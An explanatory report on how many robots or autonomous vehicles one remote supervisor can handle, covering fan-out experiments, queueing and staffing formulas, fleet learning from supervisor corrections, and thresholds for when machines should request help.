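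How long a machine can run on its own doesn't reliably predict how long people will leave it alone. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it stopped making progress. These measurements were consistently too high. They saw on video that users redirected robots before they got stuck, or gave them only short tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the average time a robot keeps making progress after a command before it stops or gets a new command.

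### What people managed in experiments

Olsen and Wood had students search a maze for ten targets with simulated robots. They gave each student 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving. Some robots stopped at any obstacle, some bounced off and carried on, and some planned a way around the obstacles they could see. The table gives the average fan-out for groups of eight people.

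| Robot's response to an obstacle | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.84 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off | 3.36 | 2.94 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path | 9.09 | 5.11 | 3.97 |

Better software raised fan-out three- to fivefold, but the planning robots lost nearly half of theirs when the maze became more cluttered.

In another test, Olsen and Wood made the robots faster, and fan-out fell because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. When the robots that stopped at obstacles went three times as fast, fan-out dropped from 2.54 to 0.89, which means one person could not keep even one robot moving all the time. The ground covered per person stayed about the same, however, because speed multiplied by the number of robots moving hardly changed. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out by 64% but raised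 the ground covered by about 80%. A company that pays its operators by the hour and is paid for distance covered would prefer the faster robots despite their lower fan-out.

Motivation also affected the results. Some of the first students, who were paid individually, did not try to work quickly. Olsen and Wood then ran the trials as races with cash prizes, and fan-out was much higher. No participant worked for more than two hours, so the figures in the table come from short, competitive sessions, not 12-hour shifts like Aurora's.

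Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people controlling one or two robots, used them to predict how long a person with three robots would take to collect nine goals, and then tested the predictions on 24 other people. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, people who had to direct robots one intersection at a time finished much sooner than predicted. They had too much to do, so they parked the robots in different areas, waited for a goal to appear near one, and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, but an operator cannot ignore a robotaxi with a passenger aboard.

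Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared the highest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of nine studies. In a drone study with little automation beyond basic flight control, the number was one. An autopilot or sound alerts raised it to two. Where software proposed plans and the person had to approve them, it was four or five. It was eight to 12 in three studies where the software handled navigation alone or the person could only veto its choices. One of these three involved missiles that needed only high-level decisions, and another involved air traffic control, where each aircraft had its own pilots.

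The trend is plausible, but the numbers are rough. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation themselves after the fact, and all the experiments took place in simulators. Some of the maximums may also reflect how many vehicles the experimenters provided. For example, one of the studies with a maximum of four vehicles did not test more than four.

### How design changes handling time

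How long a request takes to handle depends mainly on what the person has to do. The next table keeps the time between requests at 20 minutes and varies the type of help. The handling times are illustrative.

| What the person does | Time to decide and act | Fan-out | Fan-out if understanding the scene takes another 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a proposed plan | 15 seconds | 81 | 27 |
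| Draws a path | 90 seconds | 14 | 11 |
| Drives remotely | 5 minutes | 5 | 4 |

Having a person draw a path instead of driving remotely roughly triples the number of machines they can handle, and having them only approve a plan multiplies it again. The quicker the decision, the more it matters how long the person needs to understand the scene. Thirty seconds of looking around reduces the remote driver's total by one machine out of five and the plan approver's by two-thirds. For approvals, halving the time to understand the scene would raise fan-out from 27 to 41, while halving the time to decide would raise it only to 33.

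Displays therefore affect how much effort each robot takes. When Olsen and Wood cut the screen resolution so that participants had to scroll around the maze, that effort rose by 25% to 46%. In Mutzenich's *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), people watching 360-degree driving videos reacted faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. Olsen and Goodrich recommend that the display show what the person would otherwise have to remember, such as what is beside and behind the robot. Motional's requests come with a description and a proposed plan, which should shorten the time operators spend understanding the situation and planning.

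Software can also choose which machine gets help next, as Tesla's does, so the person doesn't have to. Olsen and Goodrich warn of two side effects. The person may take longer to understand the scene because they don't know why the software chose that machine, and a bad rule for choosing wastes time. If the software always picks the robot that is making the least progress, it will keep picking one with a broken wheel, when it would be best to abandon that robot.

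Software that suggests plans can cause problems too. One of the displays that Cummings and Mitchell tested predicted when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes to avoid it. Its users fixated on improving the schedule and missed drones that needed help at that moment. In the harder session, drones waited in the queue as long with this display as with a plain text table. The display that did best armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds, but predicted capacity still fell by 36% once the formula included waiting. People can also approve a wrong plan, and this risk grows as approvals get faster.

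The type of instruction affects both how long a person takes to give it and how long the machine can then run unattended. In a separate experiment by Crandall and colleagues, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes with a joystick, by telling the robot what to do at the next intersection, or by setting a series of waypoints. The joystick got a robot up to speed fastest, but needed almost constant attention to keep it at an average of only 30% of its capacity. Thirty seconds after the person turned away, a robot following waypoints was still at about 40% of capacity, while robots under the other two methods had nearly or completely stopped making progress. Setting waypoints took about as long as giving the next turn, so the longer run took almost no extra operator time.

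The advantage of waypoints shrank with a real robot in a condemned building. The robot's position estimate was imprecise, so waypoints on the map did not always match the right places on the floor. Its peak performance was higher with turn-by-turn commands, but its performance still held up better with waypoints when the operator neglected it. Drawing a path for a car has the same weakness if the car's map or position is wrong.

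### Watching machines and answering them

When one person monitors machines continuously, the number they can handle depends on how quickly they must notice trouble, and rarer trouble does not increase it. If a supervisor must look at each car every ten seconds and each look takes two seconds, they can watch at most five cars, whether each car has a problem once an hour or once a year. Even five is optimistic, because nobody watches the other four cars while the supervisor spends two minutes helping one.

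If machines request help when they need it, a person can ignore each one until it does. If the time between requests in the earlier example rises from 20 minutes to 200, fan-out rises from 11 machines per person to 101, while the person watching cars can still handle only five. This is the main reason a remote assistance centre can report dozens of cars per person and a company with safety drivers cannot.

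Olsen and Wood explain the difference with a car and a factory robot. A car moves almost only while its driver is steering, so its fan-out is one. A factory robot does nothing during a day of set-up, then runs alone for days or months. But a machine that can run alone saves no attention if someone has to watch it anyway. A user who suspects that a robot's distance counter is faulty will watch the robot to the end of its route in case it goes too far.

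In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiments, the longest delays came from problems that idle participants had not noticed. An alarm might have prevented many of these delays. Staff who watch for long periods without an alarm also become less alert, which further reduces the number of machines each person can safely supervise.

Operators can rely on requests for help only if the machines can detect that they need it. A robot that stops at a rock can report it, but one with a faulty distance counter may miss its turn and send no request. Failures like this do not appear in the request rate, so they do not lower the fan-out a company calculates from it.

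## Why a larger shared pool of supervisors needs less slack

Because requests arrive at random, a company has to pay its supervisors for some idle time, or slack. The slack it needs per machine falls as more supervisors share the same stream of requests, which is the main economic argument for large remote centres. But a fleet of a few thousand machines already achieves most of that saving.

### Occupancy and waiting

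Suppose one person answers requests that take two minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and handling times follow the exponential distribution used in the fan-out example, then:

average wait = handling time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is occupancy. A supervisor who is busy half the time keeps each request waiting for two minutes on average. At 80% the wait is eight minutes, at 90% it is 18 and at 95% it is 38. Going from 90% to 95% cuts the wage cost per request by about 5% and doubles the wait. Steadier handling times help. If every request took exactly two minutes, all these waits would halve.

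Supervisors who share requests can stay just as busy while machines wait much less. Suppose each machine needs a person once an hour, for two minutes on average, and ten supervisors look after 24 machines each. Each supervisor is busy 80% of the time, and requests wait eight minutes on average. If all ten answer requests from all 240 machines, they are still busy 80% of the time, but the average wait drops to 25 seconds. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) explain in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* that with separate queues, one supervisor can sit idle while requests pile up for another, which a shared queue prevents.

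The 25 seconds comes from the Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 and call centres still use to plan staffing. It needs only two numbers, the workload and the number of people on duty. The workload, R, is the number of machines times the request rate times the handling time, or the number of supervisors who would be busy on average. The 240 machines make 240 two-minute requests an hour, which is eight hours of work, so R is 8. From these the formula gives the probability that a request has to wait, which is 41% for ten people. The average wait follows:

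average wait = share of requests that wait × handling time / (people on duty − R)

The formula assumes that any supervisor can take any request, that requests queue in order of arrival and that none lapses. It also assumes that requests are independent, which fails when one road closure stops many cars at once. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) works out staffing for requests that come in batches. Otherwise, the independence assumption is reasonable for a large fleet, because the combined stream of requests from many unrelated machines looks random even if each machine's requests follow a pattern.

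### The square-root rule

If nobody ever had to wait, the number of requests in progress would average R and would typically stray from that average by about √R. With a workload of 4 it strays by two, or half the average. With a workload of 100 it strays by ten, or a tenth. A company therefore needs spare people in proportion to √R:

staff = R + β√R

The company chooses β according to how much waiting it will accept. In a large pool, about 22% of requests wait when β = 1 and about 3% when β = 2.

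The table applies the rule with β = 1 to machines that each make one two-minute request an hour. The last column comes from the full Erlang C formula.

| Workload | Machines | People on duty | People per unit of workload | Machines per person | Requests that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 2.00 | 15 | 33% |
| 4 | 120 | 6 | 1.50 | 20 | 28% |
| 25 | 750 | 30 | 1.20 | 25 | 25% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 110 | 1.10 | 27 | 24% |
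| 400 | 12,000 | 420 | 1.05 | 29 | 23% |

The rule is only approximate for small pools. With a workload of 1, a third of requests wait, rather than the 22% the rule predicts. A very small fleet also does worse than the first row, because somebody has to be on duty even when there is little to do.

Waits get shorter as the pool grows, even though the share of requests that wait barely changes. Among requests that wait, the average wait is two minutes in the smallest pool and six seconds in the largest, because the 420 people on duty there finish more than one request per second.

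Van Leeuwaarden and his co-authors compare the square-root rule with two other ways to staff a growing operation. If the company keeps the same few spare people whatever its size, nearly every request eventually has to wait. If it adds a fixed percentage, waiting disappears as the operation grows, but the same share of the staff sits idle at any size. A company that keeps its operator-to-robot ratio constant as its fleet grows is following the fixed-percentage rule, and may eventually pay for faster answers than it needs.

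### Where the saving runs out

Staff per unit of workload falls by almost half from the smallest fleet in the table to the largest. At a loaded wage of $30 an hour, the cost of supervision falls from $2.00 per machine-hour to $1.05. More than four-fifths of that fall comes before the fleet reaches 750 machines. Growth beyond 3,000 machines can save at most another 9%, because even supervisors who were always busy would cost $1.00 per machine-hour. Getting below $1.00 would require fewer requests, shorter handling times or lower pay.

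Crampes and Renault reach a similar conclusion in *The Repairman Problem Revisited* for small production units that fail independently. Once there are many units, the number of repairers has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of units.

This limits how much of the industry's progress pooling can explain. WeRide says its ratio rose from 10 cars per person to 40. At a fixed waiting standard of β = 1, a larger pool can at most double the ratio of a fleet with a workload of 1. So if WeRide measured both ratios the same way, at least a twofold gain probably came from other changes, such as fewer requests, quicker answers or longer waits.

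Pooling saves more when requests cannot wait. With a workload of 100, increasing staff by 18%, from 110 people to 130, cuts the share of requests that wait from 24% to about 0.25%. With a workload of 4, increasing staff by 67%, from six people to ten, still leaves about 0.9% of requests waiting. A small operator that needs near-instant answers is therefore at a much greater disadvantage than the table suggests.

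The pool includes only the people who can take a given request. Waymo's agents answer only the types of request they are certified for, so its 70 people on duty may work as several smaller pools. Splitting a workload evenly into four separate pools doubles the total slack, because each pool's slack is proportional to the square root of its workload. A workload of 100 then takes 120 people instead of 110, and a workload of 4 takes eight instead of six. The increase is smaller if some agents can answer several types of request.

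When machines improve, the supervisors' workload shrinks, and a smaller pool needs proportionally more slack. If 3,000 machines start to need help a tenth as often, their workload drops from 100 to 10, and the company needs about 13 people under the rule instead of 110. Requests fall by 90%, but staff falls by only 88%.

### The cost of a stopped machine

The square-root rule leaves the company to decide how much waiting is acceptable. Older research sets that level from the cost of a stopped machine. In factories where each worker tended several automatic machines, a machine that stopped while its worker was busy with another earned nothing until the worker was free. Statisticians call this delay machine interference. The Swedish engineer Conny Palm worked on it in the 1940s, and H. Ashcroft published an analysis of machines tended by one operator in 1950. *On the Productivity of Machines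 Tended by a Single Operator* (Joffe, 1971) calculates output when repair times vary less than exponentially distributed times.

The set-up differs from Erlang C in one way that matters for small fleets. A stopped machine makes no further requests, so overload leaves more and more machines stopped instead of producing an endless queue. This is why one person in the earlier example could never keep more than ten machines working.

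LINDO's *Machine Repair Model*, an example for users of its optimisation software, has ten machines that each run for five hours on average and then take an hour to repair. A repairer costs $30 an hour, and a stopped machine costs $350 an hour in lost production. The company has to decide how many repairers to hire.

When n machines are down, the other 10 − n break down at a combined rate of (10 − n)/5 an hour. Each busy repairer finishes one repair an hour, so the hourly repair rate is n or the number of repairers, whichever is smaller. In the long run, the number of machines down rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. This determines the probability of each value of n, and so the average number of machines down.

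| Repairers | Machines per repairer | Machines down, on average | Share of time repairers are busy | Wages plus lost production, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.09 | 98% | $1,812 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.40 | 76% | $901 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.80 | 55% | $722 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.69 | 42% | $711 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.67 | 33% | $734 |

A team of four repairers is cheapest, even though they are idle more than half the time. Cutting the team to two to keep repairers busier would lose $190 an hour.

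The best number of repairers depends on what a stopped machine costs. Four are best only if it costs more than about $260 an hour. Three are best between $50 and $260, and two between $11 and $50. So two companies with identical software and wages can sensibly run different ratios. A company with cheap delivery robots can leave them waiting longer than one with loaded trucks.

Crampes and Renault also show that it would be redundant to require installers to hire enough repairers to keep each machine available for a fixed share of the time. That result is harder to apply to vehicles on public roads, because the owner of a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane loses the fare but does not pay for the time lost by the people stuck behind it.

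### One pool for all US driving

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used Erlang C to reach the estimate, cited earlier, of 19,072 remote operators for all US driving. He started from the distance Americans drive, took a busy Friday, found the peak hour in each of two 12-hour shifts, and assumed an average speed of 45 km/h. The table shows his calculation for that day, from cars to workload.

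| Step | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road in the busiest hour | 25.3 million | 17.7 million |
| Requests per hour, at one per 397 hours of driving | about 63,700 | about 44,600 |
| Workload, at five minutes per request | about 5,310 | about 3,720 |

The two workloads add up to about 9,030 people. Goodall's total implies 9,536 on duty across the two shifts, so the slack is less than 6%. He then doubled that number because staff who work four days on and four days off need a second team to cover their days off.

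The slack is small even though the standard is strict. Goodall wanted the risk that a car needs help and finds nobody free to be no higher than the risk that a human driver becomes incapacitated, which he estimated from medical events among airline pilots. That allows about one request in 11,000 to wait, and corresponds to a β of about 3.8. In a pool this size, tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred per hour to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators.

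In Goodall's figures for Uber, a smaller pool needs more slack to meet the same standard. If Uber's worldwide trips in 2018 had been driverless, the workload would have been about 28. His estimate of 208 operators means 52 on duty at a time, nearly two for every unit of workload.

The estimate of 19,072 operators is optimistic mainly because its request rate, taken from Waymo's 2018 disengagements, is probably too low. Staffing is almost proportional to the request rate. At one request per car every ten hours, his table gives 724,424 operators, and at one an hour it gives 7.2 million, more than the 4.4 million people who then drove for a living in the US. His estimate also rises from 4,074 to 37,538 operators as handling time goes from one to ten minutes per request.

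Other assumptions matter less. Goodall put every operator in one national pool, though competing companies would each run their own. Ten equal companies at the same standard would need about 21,300 people instead of 19,072, and a hundred would need about 28,300. His shifts also leave no time for holidays, illness or breaks. May Mobility's schedule and four weeks' leave imply 5.3 people per round-the-clock seat, which would raise the national figure to about 25,000. His estimate may also be too high in one respect. The test cars drove on slow city streets, so if disengagements depend on time and not on distance, his conversion from distance to time at 45 km/h overstates how often a car needs help per hour.

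Waymo's staffing in February 2026 gives a rough check on Goodall's estimate. Its agents covered about 340 miles for each hour on duty. At that rate, the 3.2 trillion miles in Goodall's data would take about 9.3 billion hours of remote work a year, or 4.3 million people working 42 hours a week. That is more than 200 times his estimate and about as many people as drove for a living. It is too high as a forecast because Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities, its staff total includes the people who handle collisions, and it may keep more agents on duty than the workload requires. But the comparison shows that Goodall's low number comes from the assumed request rate and handling time, and that pooling contributes very little.

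### Remote drivers for trucks

Remote driving gains much less from pooling. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* tested pooling on simulated freight tours in the Dutch province of South Holland, calibrated to data from real trucks. A truck requests a remote driver when it is ready to leave, and the driver stays with it until the trip ends. The simulation adds up to three minutes for the driver to take over and a 45-minute rest after 4.5 hours of driving.

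The average tour lasted 7.4 hours, of which the truck drove for 3.7 and spent the rest loading, unloading or standing idle. Remote drivers can drive other trucks during those stops, so one could expect at most about two trucks per driver if all the tours ran at the same time. A bigger pool cannot raise this limit, because each trip occupies a driver for nearly an hour.

In a nine-hour shift, 125 remote drivers replaced the 250 drivers of an ordinary fleet. The day's work took 598 minutes instead of 560. After allowing for the longer day, the researchers estimated a labour saving of 47%, compared with the 40% mentioned earlier for 1.7 trucks per driver, which caused no delay. With 3.3 trucks per driver, trucks that had to queue waited 85 minutes on average, and the work took 86% longer.

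The 47% saving is based on paying all 250 drivers for the full 560 minutes. If the company paid them only for tours averaging 7.4 hours, the saving would be about a third. The same problem affects the study's most striking result, a saving of 67% when 250 remote drivers handle 800 trucks over 24 hours. The calculation includes about 24.5 hours of pay for each of the 800 ordinary drivers. Their tours would take a total of about 5,900 hours, while staffing 250 remote seats throughout would take about 6,400. A real centre would have fewer people working at quiet times, but the 67% is a poor guide to what it would save.

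These figures exclude the cost of waiting trucks, but the researchers cite a Dutch estimate that an hour of a truck's time, including its driver, is worth €38. Moving from 1.7 to two trucks per driver saves about 154 hours of remote driving, or €4,800 at the French ministry's €31 an hour. If each of the 250 trucks waits a total of ten minutes in the day, near the top of the range in the simulation, the waiting costs about €1,600 at the Dutch rate, and the move still saves money. If each waits ten minutes before every one of its four trips, the waiting costs about €6,300, and the company would do better to keep the extra drivers. The €38 is too high for a truck without a driver on board, but it also leaves out late deliveries and blocked loading docks.

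The square-root rule suggests that adding trucks to the simulation, which covered only 1% of the region's freight tours, would not bring the much larger gains the researchers expect. A pool of 125 drivers has already captured most of the gain from pooling, and more trucks on the same timetable would bring the same morning peak. Larger savings would have to come from spreading departures over the day. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025) study ride-hailing with fewer remote drivers than vehicles in *Human in the Loop Automation*, and distinguish three cases by how much vehicle capacity is available. Adding drivers cannot help much when there are too few cars for the passengers.

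## How requests for help become rarer

Once a fleet has a few thousand machines, most further savings have to come from shorter answers or machines that need help less often. Supervisors help make requests rarer, because each answer gives the company an example of what the software should have done.

### From an answer to a software update

Motional told Markey that path plans reviewed by people can become training data that reduces the need for assistance across its fleet. In the case of the blocked pick-up lane, the car would request help, the agent would suggest two lane changes, and Motional would log the exchange with the car's sensor data. If a reviewer approved the suggested path, engineers would add it to the driving software's training data, test the new version and install it in every car. If the training worked, no car in the fleet would need help with that kind of blockage again.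 Motional did not say how many of its logged plans lead to an update.

Reviewing agents' answers matters because software learns from bad answers as readily as from good ones. Without review, a mistake like the answer that sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus could spread to every car. May Mobility regularly searches its records for sessions its agents could have handled better and rebuilds them as simulations, but it uses these to train agents, not cars.

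Some requests call for a repair or a redesign instead of more training data. *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*, a post by Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling robots with remote support, gives the example of a suction cup that is wearing out. The robot keeps dropping parcels, and its software may not trace the failures to the cup, but a person looking at the camera image can often see the cause.

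Part of a supervisor's wage is therefore an investment. Suppose one kind of request takes a minute to answer. At a loaded wage of $30 an hour, with supervisors busy half the time, each answer costs $1. If each car makes this request once every 100 hours of driving, a fleet with 1,600 cars in service makes it 16 times an hour and spends about $140,000 a year answering it. If engineers need 1,000 examples to fix the problem, the fleet collects them in less than three days. The company would have paid for those answers anyway, so its only extra cost is the engineering. If the engineering costs $50,000, the fix pays for itself in about four months.

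A fleet with 100 cars in service would need six weeks to collect the examples and almost six years to recover the $50,000. Large fleets therefore gain more from the same fix. This advantage keeps growing with fleet size, while the gain from pooling supervisors levels off.

### What companies report

The companies' evidence that requests have become rarer is weak. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these shares do not show how the total changed. Suppose its cars made 100 requests over a certain distance in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other ten have not changed, static obstacles now cause fewer than one request over that distance, and the total has fallen by 89%. If the total is still 100, requests about other problems have grown from ten to 94. In both cases, requests about static obstacles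 have fallen about 140-fold relative to the others, so the cars have probably become better at handling such obstacles. Motional attributes this to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres.

Labour can also fall by less than the number of requests, because the easiest requests tend to go first. If the 90 obstacle requests took 20 seconds each and the other ten took three minutes each, either group would take half an hour in total. Eliminating the obstacle requests would cut the number of requests by 90% but the work by only half.

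According to Elektroniktidningen, WeRide went from 10 vehicles per operator to 40 in a year, an increase too large for pooling alone to explain. But if the earlier ratio was nearer 20, the top of the range WeRide later gave, it only doubled, and pooling could in principle explain that even if the cars need help as often as before.

Waymo wrote that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile and that it expects this to continue. It tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it must know the rate, but it published neither the rate nor a starting date for the comparison. The fall could be a fifth or nine-tenths. A second staff count from Waymo would give outsiders a rough trend even without the rate. In February 2026 its fleet drove about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty, and pooling can add little to that in a fleet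 of its size. A much higher figure in a later year would mean fewer requests, shorter answers or busier agents.

Only Plus One Robotics reports how often its robots need help. In a sample of 60 robots at five customers, its remote staff intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about one in 66. If all the picks date from 2023, the year the company mentions, and the robots ran around the clock, each robot needed help about seven times an hour. The company says each intervention stops a robot for 5 to 10 seconds, so one person working without pause could cover 50 to 100 robots.

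Plus One published only this rate, which does not show a trend. The company also sells the service, and its savings figures are hard to reconcile. It says 300,000 interventions in one warehouse would cost $15 million with local staff and $750,000 with remote staff, a saving of $47.50 each. At that rate, 3.8 million interventions would have saved about $180 million, but the company claims savings of nearly $5 million.

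### Experiments with robots that learn from supervisors

Software that learns by copying people tends to make small mistakes that take it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes bigger mistakes. Researchers deal with this by letting the robot work, correcting it when it goes wrong and adding the corrections to its training data, a method called dataset aggregation, or DAgger.

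In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended the method to many robots that share one control program and a small group of supervisors. At each step, the software scores every robot by how much it needs a person and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Robots that score below a threshold get no help, even if a supervisor is idle.

To compare ways of dividing up the supervisors' time, they defined a measure called return on human effort:

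return on human effort = (supervisors / robots) × tasks completed / (1 + supervisor time spent helping)

The 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero. Suppose ten supervisors give 100 robots 99 units of help while the robots complete 1,000 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 1,000 / (1 + 99), or 1. If the robots then complete another 1,000 tasks with only 25 more units of help, the return rises to 0.1 × 2,000 / (1 + 124), or 1.6. A rising return means that the robots are learning to complete more tasks per unit of help. The measure leaves out the time supervisors spend waiting, so a company that pays for idle time would get a different ranking if it counted hours on duty.

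The researchers simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks, which were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. A fully trained program acted as the supervisors. The researchers' method, C.U.R., first helps robots that are stuck, then those whose software is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. It achieved a higher return than the alternatives on all three tasks, by up to 8.8 times.

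After training, the researchers ran the robots for another 10,000 steps with no help except a reset when a robot fell or dropped the cube. The table gives the average number of completed tasks and resets for the whole fleet.

| How the robots had learned | Two legs: tasks / resets | Four legs: tasks / resets | Hand: tasks / resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from demonstrations recorded beforehand | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
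| Also from help given to robots picked at random | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
| Also from help given by C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |
| The program that played the supervisor | 894 / 115 | 293 / 1 | 21,609 / 1,202 |

These results are good evidence that supervising robots reduces how much supervision they need later. On the walking tasks, robots that learned from help allocated by C.U.R. needed 94% to 98% fewer resets than robots that learned only from recorded demonstrations. Robots that learned from randomly allocated help needed about 80% fewer with four legs and 97% fewer with two. In the original comparison, the researchers gave the demonstration-only robots enough extra demonstrations to match the supervisor time that C.U.R. used, so the advantage seems to come from teaching the robots in situations where they were struggling.

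On the hand task, resets rose more than fourfold while completed tasks rose 86-fold, so resets per task fell from 7.5 to about 0.4. A robot that does more work also runs into problems more often, so requests should be measured per mile or task as well as per hour.

The choice of which robot to help mattered less. Measured by tasks completed, robots picked for help at random learned 97% as much as those picked by C.U.R. on the two-legged task, 81% as much on the four-legged task, and 22% more on the hand task. The 8.8-fold advantage comes from the training period, when the speed of getting stuck robots moving again also mattered.

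The researchers also varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them, which left no time for teaching. The fleet completed nearly the same number of tasks with 25 supervisors as with 50, and ten supervisors gave the highest return. If a company assigns more robots to each supervisor too early, its staff could likewise spend all their time freeing the same machines and never produce the examples the robots need to stop getting stuck.

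C.U.R.'s advantage nearly disappeared when two of the researchers supervised four real robot arms that pushed a cube to a target. Hoque and his co-authors suggest that people chose arbitrarily among equally good pushes, which made the software uncertain about which to copy even though it did not need help. The simulations also assumed that supervisors understand a robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. Real supervisors need time for both, so the simulated returns are probably too high.

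### When a machine should ask

A company can also reduce requests without improving the software, by letting its machines take more chances. Ideally, a machine asks for help when:

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

The chance of error here is the machine's error rate minus the person's. If the machine would be wrong 10% of the time and the person 4%, asking prevents six errors per 100 requests. The cost of asking includes the supervisor's time and the time the machine spends waiting.

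Suppose a wrong pick by a warehouse arm costs $10, because it damages a parcel or someone has to clear a jam. A request takes 30 seconds from a supervisor who earns $30 an hour and is busy half the time, so it costs 50 cents. If waiting costs nothing and the supervisor is always right, the arm should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5%.

Each hour, 12 of the arm's picks are uncertain. The chance of error is 40% on one of them, 10% on two, 4% on three and 1% on six. The table shows the results of different thresholds.

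| The arm asks when its chance of error is | Requests per hour | Arms per person | Errors per hour | Supervision plus errors, per arm-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above zero | 12 | 5 | 0 | $6.00 |
| above 2% | 6 | 10 | 0.06 | $3.60 |
| above 5% | 3 | 20 | 0.18 | $3.30 |
| above 20% | 1 | 60 | 0.38 | $4.30 |
| never | 0 | no limit | 0.78 | $7.80 |

The cheapest threshold is 5%, with 20 arms per person. Raising it to 20% triples the ratio to 60, but also doubles the errors and costs $1 more per arm-hour. The ratio rises only because the company has set the software to request help less often, so an outsider who saw the ratio alone would mistakenly think that the software had become much better.

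A company has a reason to make its machines ask for help less often if other people pay for some of their errors. If the customer whose parcel breaks bears $6 of the $10 cost of an error, the best threshold for the company is 12.5%. Its arms then ask once an hour and each person covers 60 of them, although 20 would be best for the company and its customer together. With robotaxis, other road users can bear much of the cost of an error.

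A low threshold for requesting help can also be sensible. Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, which lowers its ratio of cars to operators. Operators' answers are also useful as training data, especially while the software is new. A young fleet should therefore request help more often than the formula suggests, and raise its threshold as the answers become less useful for training. C.U.R. similarly leaves stuck robots idle at first so that supervisors can spend their time teaching.

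The rule works only if the machine can accurately estimate its chance of error, because a machine that underestimates it will continue without asking for help.

### What pushes the rate back up

The request rate rises again when machines encounter conditions their training did not cover. WeRide's ratio of three cars per operator in Saudi Arabia may be an example, although a new operation also needs a minimum number of staff.

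A small share of cars that need more supervision can change the fleet's average a great deal. A thousand cars at 40 per person need 25 people on duty. Adding 100 cars at three per person requires 33 more people and lowers the fleet's ratio from 40 to 19. A company's ratio can therefore fall during rapid expansion even as its cars improve in every city, and rise after expansion stops even with little technical progress.

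Bad weather can increase requests for help even in a familiar city. Snow hides lane markings and heavy rain interferes with sensors, so a request rate measured in a dry summer probably understates the help needed in winter. Roads and warehouses also change over time. Plus One Robotics says packages get bigger around the end-of-year holidays and come in seasonal colours and patterns. The company says the mix of parcels sometimes changes faster than it can affordably update its software, so people have to fill in until the update is ready.

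Some things are too rare for robots to learn to handle quickly. Plus One's examples include loose rubbish from broken packages and long rolls of paper tangled with parcels on the conveyor. A robot may go days without meeting one of these, but there are a great many kinds.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 kinds of problem, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third most common occurs a third as often, and so on. Fixing the ten most common removes 39% of the original requests. Fixing the next 90 removes another 30%, and the last 900 cause the remaining 31%. Each fix costs about as much as the one before but removes fewer requests.

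At some point it is cheaper to keep paying people to answer requests than to fix the problems that cause them. With the earlier figures of $1 per answer and $50,000 per fix, a fix pays for itself within a year only if it prevents at least 50,000 requests. For a fleet with 1,600 cars in service, the problem must come up at least once every 280 hours of driving. With ten times as many cars, it is worth fixing problems that come up once every 2,800 hours. Larger fleets should therefore end up with lower request rates, though never zero, even if their engineers are no better.

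### Better machines and better workers

A company's ratio can also rise because its supervisors get better at the work. The best evidence comes from cotton weaving. In 1802, an American weaver worked one handloom. A century later, a weaver tended seven or eight power looms and produced more than 25 times as much cloth an hour. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, worked out how much of this growth came from inventions and how much from the weavers.

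A power loom needed a person when its bobbin ran out or a thread broke, so a weaver worked much like a supervisor who answers requests. The table uses Bessen's figures for mills that made similar coarse cloth.

| Mill | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom, 1810 (estimate) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lawrence Company, 1835 | 1.84 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Lawrence Company, 1855 | 3.43 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
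| Boott Mills, 1876 | 5.7 | 4.05 | 23.1 |
| Three mills, 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 |

The Lawrence Company in Lowell, Massachusetts, used largely the same looms in 1855 as in 1835, and each produced about as much cloth per hour, but the average weaver tended almost twice as many. Output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of this growth to technical improvements, such as automatic adjustment of thread tension and a better machine for preparing cotton. He attributes another 0.1 points to higher wages, which gave the mill a reason to use more looms and fewer weavers, and nearly all the rest to what the weavers learned on the job.

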